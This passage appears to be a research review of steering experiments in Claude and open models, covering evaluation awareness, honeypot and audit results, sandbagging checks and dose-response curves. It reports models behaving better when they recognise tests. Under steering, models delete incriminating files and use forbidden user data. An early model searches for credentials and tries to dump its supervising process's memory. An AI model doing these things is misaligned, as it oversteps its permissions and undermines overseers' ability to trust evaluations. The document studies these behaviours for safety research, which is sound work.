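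The effect claim is therefore well supported for the strongest directions. The concept claim would benefit from a stricter control, because the random latents differed from the chosen ones in more than their labels. Several of the chosen latents were highly active on the honeypots and had become more active during training. The latent for JSON colons had also become more active, so inhibiting it at the same strength would show whether the label makes a difference.

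Unedited Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots, so the strongest inhibition raised Sonnet 4.5's rate most of the way to the older model's. On research sabotage, however, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, and inhibition raised Sonnet 4.5's rate by only a few percentage points. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement over older models.

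The early snapshot was more sensitive to the edits than the final model. Before any edits, it mentioned tests less often and took slightly more misaligned actions. Inhibiting almost any of the directions eliminated its mentions of tests, and in some cases raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to tests. But the final model still mentioned tests under some of the same edits, so those edits may simply have removed less of its awareness.

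### Fifty automated audits

The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 automated audits, in which another AI model invents a scenario, plays it out over many turns and scores the result. They used weaker steering, because longer conversations became incoherent more easily. Inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content" or the "fictional vs. real" vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random latents. No edit made the model behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

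In one audit, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". The unedited model did not use the data. With the "Fake or suspicious content" latent inhibited, the model used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. In most cases the edited model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

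The auditor's messages depend on the model's replies, so the edited and unedited models faced different conversations. If an edited model agrees to a small request, the auditor may follow it with a worse one. Some of the increase could therefore come from the auditor's messages. The random latents are a useful control because the auditor could respond to their effects in the same way.

### Damaged reasoning, mixed directions or missing words

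An edit can reduce both mentions of tests and good behaviour without the first reduction causing the second, for example by damaging the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the unedited model refused to delete incriminating files. With a "testing vs. conversation" vector inhibited, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that the unedited model does not usually misbehave this way. The edit may have made it carry out every available action, or may have worsened the model's reasoning.

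The control with random latents is evidence against general damage, but two edits of equal length can do different amounts of harm. A better control would use random directions that lower performance on unrelated tasks as much as the evaluation-awareness edit does. Confusion also doesn't easily explain the audit with the user data, since the edited model correctly stated the rule it was breaking.

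Anthropic also considers that a latent's direction might combine test recognition with ethical behaviour. If (1, 0) represents recognising tests and (0, 1) represents acting ethically, a latent halfway between them has the direction (0.71, 0.71). Subtracting twice this direction lowers both components by 1.42. The model would mention tests less and misbehave more, even if recognising tests had no influence on its behaviour.

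Anthropic thinks this is less likely because its contrastive sentences don't mention good or bad conduct, and the latents' top examples aren't about ethics. The argument is weaker for "Fake or suspicious content". A latent that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" might help the model recognise a dishonest request as well as a fake scenario. Inhibiting it could make the model more trusting in general, which would fit its compliance with harmful instructions in the audits.

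To separate these explanations, researchers could inhibit the latent on harmful requests that the model has no reason to see as a test. If refusals fell just as much, the effect would not be specific to tests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic similarly suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also consider this in real use, and the evaluations would not overstate its good behaviour.

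Another approach is to study a behavior unrelated to ethics. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on a variable's data type) to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model behave during evaluation as if it were deployed. A direction that mixed test recognition with ethics would not easily explain a change in type hints. This is good evidence that steering can suppress a response to being tested, but only in a model trained to respond that way.

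Inhibition might change the model's behaviour only by preventing it from writing "this is a test", if those words themselves affect what it does next, as "wait" might in a reasoning model. In the audits, edits that reduced mentions of tests more also tended to increase concerning behaviour more. Anthropic says this would fit whether the behaviour depends on the written words or on the recognition behind them. The file-deletion case suggests that recognition can matter even when unwritten, because the unedited model had refused without mentioning a test.

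A direct experiment would change only the text. Researchers could delete the sentence about being tested from an unedited response and let the model continue, or insert it into a response where they had inhibited the latent. Jonnalagadda (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted and removed such sentences in the reasoning of open-weight models and found limited effects on behaviour. If the same were true of Claude, recognising a test would affect its behaviour more than writing that it was being tested.

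*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind than after the second. An edit that suppresses both kinds could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common.

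A model can also stop mentioning that it is being tested and still recognise the test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a tool that describes activations in words, to look for awareness that the model had not expressed. In a blackmail scenario, inhibition removed nearly all mentions of being tested, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The model's remaining good behaviour could still depend on recognising the test.

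In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua argues for steering the model until it never mentions a test, because spoken and unspoken awareness of being tested probably decrease together. A reply to the post objects that the same steering might instead suppress other traits, such as the model's awareness of what influences its decisions. In that case, the model would stop mentioning the test but still be influenced by it.

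### What the latents predict without an edit

To study the natural mechanism, Anthropic checked whether the four latents predicted the model's behavior without edits. The researchers used the early snapshot because the final model produced too few responses that didn't mention testing, and they ran it ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. They sorted the 1,000 responses by whether the model misbehaved and whether it mentioned a test, and found that it did both in almost none of them.

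The latents were modestly more active when the model mentioned a test. This may be only because the averages included the model's own response, so the latents could have been reacting to the remark itself. Among responses with no such remark, the latents predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. The predictions were even weaker when the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone.

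The prompt-only result also rests on only 100 sets of latent values, despite its 1,000 responses, because each prompt produces the same activations for all ten of its responses. The comparison is therefore between prompts, and it can't explain why the model behaves well on one run of a prompt and badly on another. A more blatant prompt might also make the latents more active and the right choice more obvious, without one causing the other.

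The natural-mechanism claim remains open, because the latents could play an important role even though their activations predict behavior only weakly. Suppose every honeypot looks about equally artificial, so that the sum of the four activations is always between 2.9 and 3.1. Differences this small would predict very little about the model's behavior, even if lowering the sum to 1 would make it misbehave often.

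Anthropic argues that the rise in "Fake or suspicious content" during training is likely to be partly responsible for the improvement in behaviour, because inhibiting the latent made behaviour worse. The argument is plausible, but as with latent #10 in GPT-4o, the researchers may have subtracted much more than the rise. The direct test would again be to swap in natural values, this time by giving the latents in the final model their values from the early snapshot on the same prompt. If misaligned actions returned to the early snapshot's rate, the rise would account for the improvement. The SAE worked on both snapshots, so the experiment should be feasible, but it would need many more than 100 prompts because the early snapshot misbehaved only slightly more often than the final model.

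### Later system cards

Anthropic has repeated the inhibition experiments on later models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it stopped training on scenarios that resembled honeypots and again inhibited both latents and contrastive vectors. For Opus 4.6 and then Claude Mythos Preview, it used only contrastive vectors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, also reports using only contrastive vectors. The table summarises the automated audits.

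| Model | Directions inhibited | Controls | Effect on misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | latents and contrastive vectors | random latents | modest increase; similar but weaker with controls |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 contrastive vectors | unrelated sentence pairs | moderate increase with one vector; much smaller with the others and controls |
| Mythos Preview | 3 contrastive vectors | unrelated sentence pairs | moderate increase with all three; smaller or not significant with controls |
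| Mythos 5 | 3 contrastive vectors | 5 unrelated sentence pairs | clear increase with one vector; comparable or smaller with controls |

In the Opus 4.5 tests, the random latents used as controls also increased misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic concluded that some of the effect came from pushing the model into unnatural states. Inhibition had no effect on the research-sabotage scenarios. Anthropic infers that recognising tests influences Opus 4.5 less than it did Sonnet 4.5, although the vectors and evaluations were different. Hua tentatively attributes this to the new training, which may have made the model rely less on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

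The new controls suit contrastive vectors better than random latents did. One is computed from the pair "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station.", in the same way as the vectors under test. But the researchers did not edit any SAE latents in the 2026 experiments, so those results, unlike the earlier ones, provide no evidence about SAE latents.

The concept claim also remains uncertain for the new vectors. Anthropic cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that inhibiting the "testing vs. conversation" vector may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and says some internal experiments support this. The vector with the clearest effect in Mythos 5 came from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed. These prompts describe behaviour as well as observation, so Anthropic's earlier defence that its sentences didn't mention good or bad behaviour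 doesn't seem to apply.

In the transcripts that changed most, Mythos 5 often identified a problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) uses the same three vectors only to measure awareness, and warns that they may pick up unrelated concepts.

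### Do labelled latents reveal hidden ability?

Researchers have also used these edits to check whether a model is scoring below its true ability on purpose. Anthropic inhibited evaluation-awareness vectors in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during a test of practical biology knowledge, and neither model's scores changed significantly. These results are reassuring only if the edit would have raised the scores of a model that was underperforming on purpose.

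A small independent experiment on Llama 3.3 70B tested this with a model known to be underperforming. A system prompt lowered its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice science and security questions from 58.6% to 15.6%. The researchers then steered with 15 latents that they had chosen by hand from automatic labels, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

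Some latents related to testing or deliberate underperformance recovered more accuracy than unrelated latents, and about as much as latents for expertise or truthfulness. But a latent for Japanese emoticons also recovered accuracy, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A latent for "best/optimal performance", which they had expected to help, had no significant effect.

The baseline makes small recoveries hard to interpret. With four options per question, random guessing would give 25% accuracy, above the underperforming model's 15.6%. An edit that only made the model answer at random would score a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/43, or about 22%, without revealing any knowledge. The researchers also left garbled answers out of the calculation, so an edit that garbled many answers could still score well on the rest.

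The experiment did not include steering with random directions at the same layer, and a few unrelated latents are a poor substitute, so it doesn't establish that labelled latents work better than random ones. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a preliminary study of a smaller model. That study included controls and had some negative results, but it used no SAE and its steering may have been too weak. Steering has not yet clearly succeeded on a model known to be underperforming, so the unchanged biology scores are weak evidence that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had no hidden ability.

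## How the strength of an edit changes its effect

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a latent whose effect reverses as the edit gets stronger. Researchers often choose the steering strength that gives the largest effect while leaving the output coherent, as OpenAI did with persona latents and Anthropic did with evaluation awareness. Describing the result at that strength as what the latent does can wrongly imply that a weaker edit would do less of the same thing.

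### Two ways to stop a search for credentials

In one session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a digitally signed code change). The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign it, but the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the memory of its supervising process. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools that can dump a running program's memory.

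The researchers repeatedly sampled new continuations of this session while adding or subtracting the latent's direction at every token, and measured how often the model kept looking for credentials and how often it refused. Subtracting the direction reduced the searching because the model no longer considered searching and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, this time because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. These refusals appeared at strengths well below those that degraded the output, so general damage is unlikely to explain them.

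In other settings, for which Anthropic gives no figures, moderate steering made a misaligned action more common and stronger steering suppressed it through refusals.

### One latent, three possible findings

An invented example shows how much the choice of strength can matter. Suppose the model considers searching for credentials with probability $c$ and, if it does, refuses with probability $r$. It then searches with probability

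$$s = c(1-r)$$

Adding the latent raises both $c$ and $r$, but $r$ starts to rise only at higher doses. The dose in the table is the length of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation's length.

| Dose | Searches | Refuses | Uses ordinary means | Garbled | Finding from this dose alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | removing the latent prevents searching |
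| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% | (no edit) |
| 0.05 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 0% | the latent promotes searching |
| 0.10 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | the latent has no effect |
| 0.20 | 9% | 81% | 10% | 0% | the latent suppresses searching |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | the latent suppresses searching completely |

At a dose of 0.05, for example, $c$ is 75% and $r$ is 20%, so the model searches 60% of the time. Each finding gives the correct search rate for its dose, but none describes the latent's effect in general. A gradient calculated at dose 0 would predict the rise at 0.05 but get the sign of the change wrong at 0.20.

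Testing one dose in each direction doesn't solve the problem. The search rates at 0.20 and −0.20 differ by only one percentage point, though each edit lowered the rate by about 30 points. Anthropic reports the difference between positive and negative steering for its experiments with emotion and persona vectors. That difference is a good measure when the two directions have opposite effects, but it would miss the effect of a latent like this one.

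### Content and connotation

Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. A small increase makes the model more likely to think of the action and take it. A large increase strengthens the negative judgement enough to trigger what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit", which overrides the action.

To support this, the researchers compared the latent's direction with emotion vectors they had computed from stories about characters feeling each emotion. The ten most similar vectors all represented negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent's direction. That is probably more than chance, since two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01. But at 0.13, any one of these emotions accounts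 for less than 2% of the direction's squared length. The ten matches also aren't independent evidence, because vectors for similar emotions are likely to resemble one another.

The steering experiments with emotion vectors provide some further support. Vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" had the opposite effect. Negative emotion can make the model more cautious, but these experiments don't show that it causes the refusals in the credential session.

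A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and a strong signal of unsafe code triggers a refusal. To test this, researchers could remove the components along the emotion vectors from the latent's direction and steer with the rest, as Chanin and colleagues did when they removed the component for the letter S from the latent for "short". If the refusals remained, the emotional connotation would not be needed to explain them. Researchers could also hold the model's activation along the refusal direction at its unedited value while adding the latent. If searching then kept rising with the strength of the edit, refusal would be the cause of the reversal.

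The claim about the natural mechanism also remains untested. The latent was active while the unedited model searched for credentials, so its natural level in that session evidently wasn't enough to stop the search. Anthropic gives the steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length but doesn't relate it to the latent's own range, so the refusals might begin at values the latent sometimes reaches without steering, or only far beyond them.

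### The same latent at different stages of training

A latent's effect can also change as the model is trained. Anthropic compared the pretrained model with the post-trained one and found that cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had become more common, while deception and destructive actions had become slightly less common. The researchers tried to trace these changes to particular latents, but the latents' causal effects often changed over post-training. They found no clear correlation between a latent's effect when steered and how much its activation had shifted.

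Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 in an early snapshot, and each unit of activation raises the score for some action by 1. In the final model its activation is 3, but each unit lowers the score by 1. Its contribution to the score has gone from +2 to −3. A researcher who steered only the early snapshot and saw the activation rise would wrongly conclude that training had strengthened a cause of the action. Researchers therefore have to measure the latent's effect in both snapshots before they attribute a change in behaviour to a change in activation.

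A shift in the dose-response curve could reverse an edit's effect in this way without changing what the latent represents. If training made the model refuse at lower doses, the same edit might promote an action early in training and suppress it later. Anthropic does not report testing this. In some cases, the researchers had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour, and found examples that had directly reinforced it.

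### Golden Gate Claude

Researchers have steered SAE latents at high strengths since at least May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version of the model called Golden Gate Claude. For most latents, Templeton's team tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

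Templeton and colleagues suspect that they need values outside the natural range because they edit one latent at a time, whereas several related latents would be active together on ordinary text. If so, an extreme value of one latent may substitute for ordinary values of several. The result would then show what effect the group can have, but not how much this latent contributes to it. An extreme value may also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use.

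How well the latent's label fits also depends on how strongly the latent activates. Its highest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, objects that most of the text that activates the latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations matter most because they influence the model's behaviour most. Even so, clamping the latent at ten times its maximum activation tests the label above the range where it fits best.

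### A usable range and its side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 latents related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet, using nine steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, accuracy on two knowledge tests stayed close to normal between −5 and 5, which the researchers called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range.

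The range of usable strengths, the "sweet spot", is much wider than the latent's natural range. The researchers refer to the earlier work for details of the steering, and in that work a strength of 1 means the latent's highest natural activation. On that scale, natural values lie between 0 and 1, so most of the sweet spot consists of values the latent never takes without editing. Normal test scores therefore don't show that an edit is natural.

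Within this range, many edits had the expected effects. Moving the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" latent from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A latent for "gender bias awareness" raised the score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%. The abortion latent didn't seem to be active on text about immigration, nor the gender latent on text about age, so the researchers couldn't have predicted these off-target effects from the labels.

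These side effects weaken the concept claim. The latent changed age bias at least as much as gender bias, but "this latent controls gender bias" would have looked like a reasonable description if only the gender-bias results had been published. Some of the spillover may not come from the SAE. In preliminary tests, changing the prompt affected answers about abortion and immigration about as specifically as steering did, which suggests that the model's answers on the two subjects may be linked however researchers influence them.

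Increasing either the "neutrality and impartiality" latent or the "multiple perspectives" latent tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested. Increasing the first may have slightly reduced accuracy on the bias questions, but increasing the second did not. The researchers sampled ten responses per question, so small differences may be noise.

### Coffee, tea and tennis

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) used public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the main steps of Templeton and colleagues' work. Some latents had sensible labels, and steering with some of these worked as expected. For example, adding a coffee latent changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Other latents had misleading labels. One labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", and subtracting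 it made the model write "casket" where it had written "coffin".

They also found that small changes in strength could change the result. The table shows how the model continued two prompts under different steering coefficients.

| Latent's label | Prompt | Coefficient | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | a margarita |
| | | 5 | coffee |
| | | 6 | hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
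| | | 8 | hot tea, then garbled text about grinding coffee |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | baseball |
| | | 1 | soccer |
| | | 2 | tennis |

A researcher who tried only a coefficient of 1 might conclude that the tennis latent represents soccer. But Ronge and colleagues show only one output per strength, generated with some randomness, so chance could account for some of these changes. Measuring the probability of each word over many strengths would give a real dose-response curve. Ronge and colleagues present their results as cautionary examples and don't estimate how often such problems occur.

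Ronge and colleagues also criticize the 2024 "sweet spot", arguing that normal scores on knowledge tests might only mean that the latents had little influence on the model. This is a fair objection to using those tests alone, but the measured changes in bias and political answers show that at least some of the latents had substantial effects within that range.

### Why soccer can come before tennis

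A model's output can pass through soccer as an edit gets stronger even if the edited latent doesn't represent soccer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that, as steering gets stronger, most words become more probable up to some point and then less probable. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it.

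In their model, adding $\alpha$ times a vector changes each word's logit along a straight line. If word $i$ starts with logit $\ell_i$ and gains $g_i$ per unit of steering, its probability is

$$p_i(\alpha) = \frac{e^{\ell_i + \alpha g_i}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k + \alpha g_k}}$$

The logarithm of this probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \ln p_i}{d\alpha} = g_i - \sum_k p_k g_k$$

A word gains probability while its slope is above the probability-weighted average slope of all words. Steering makes words with larger slopes more probable, so the average keeps rising until it exceeds every slope but the largest.

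For example, suppose the logits for baseball, soccer and tennis are 4, 3 and 0, and their slopes are 0, 2 and 4:

| Strength | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 2 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The most likely word changes from baseball to soccer to tennis with increasing strength, as it did in Llama. The vector raises tennis most at every strength, but soccer starts out much more likely than tennis.

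Searching for credentials and refusing could compete in the same way. If adding the "unsafe and risky code" latent makes both more likely relative to ordinary work, and has a larger effect on refusing, searching will first rise and then fall as the edit gets stronger. The reversal alone is therefore not evidence that the latent has two opposed roles. This is only an analogy, because the theorem is about single words, while a refusal or a search takes many tokens and several decisions.

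Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their predictions on eleven language models, using differences between average activations instead of SAE latents. They also found that the peak differs between contexts, so a strength chosen on one set of prompts may be too weak or too strong on another.

### Curves that don't reverse

In some studies, the effect does not reverse as the edit gets stronger. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly straight response curves for all five moral values it studied in Llama 3.1 8B, including when the researchers steered with the top ten SAE latents for each value. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that effects grew steadily with strength until the output collapsed. A steady rise is good evidence for the strengths tested, but the effect could still reverse at higher ones.

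Strengthening an edit can have different effects for different vectors, even within one model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared vectors for five traits, each built from a probe and an SAE decoder. The effects of two grew until the output collapsed. A third, for eagerness to use tools, made performance worse at intermediate strengths and produced a new, stable behaviour at high ones. The other two suppressed the model's habit of asking the user but didn't replace it with another action. A vector's length didn't predict which pattern it followed.

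*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes another effect that peaks at intermediate strength. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrected itself after steering had pulled it off topic, most often at strengths just below the threshold the researchers had calibrated for each latent. However, the peak rate was roughly two of about 226 responses (1%), so the shape of this curve is uncertain. Latents also differed in sensitivity, so one fixed strength made the model produce gibberish with some latents and had too little effect with others. Measuring strength in multiples of each latent's maximum may partly explain why Anthropic's 29 latents shared a usable range.

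### Reporting an edit

A stated strength is hard to interpret without its unit. Ronge and colleagues say in their main text that their coefficient multiplies the latent's existing contribution, so an inactive latent would stay inactive at any strength. In their appendix, the coefficient multiplies the latent's direction, which would add the same amount to every text. Neither description relates the coefficient to the latent's highest activation, so a strength of 5 in their experiments can't be compared with a strength of 5 in Anthropic's.

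Researchers should report an edit's strength both as a fraction of the activation's length and as a multiple of the latent's natural maximum. The fraction shows how much the edit disturbs the activation, and the multiple shows whether the latent ever reaches that value naturally. For example, suppose a typical activation has a length of 100, and two latents contribute vectors of length 4 and 20 at their natural maximums. Steering either latent at 0.10 adds a vector of length 10, which is two and a half times the first latent's maximum but half the second's.

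Researchers should also report the effects of an edit at several strengths in both directions, including some within the latent's natural range. At each strength, they should count refusals, garbled replies and ordinary solutions separately, since all three can lower the rate of an unwanted action. They should test other behaviours at the same strengths, because a side effect may appear at a lower strength than the intended effect. Steering random latents at those strengths would show how much of each change is specific to the chosen latent.

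These details can change which claims an experiment supports. If the latent in the invented credential example never contributed more than 0.04 of a typical activation's length, every edit in the table would support an effect claim but not a natural-mechanism claim.
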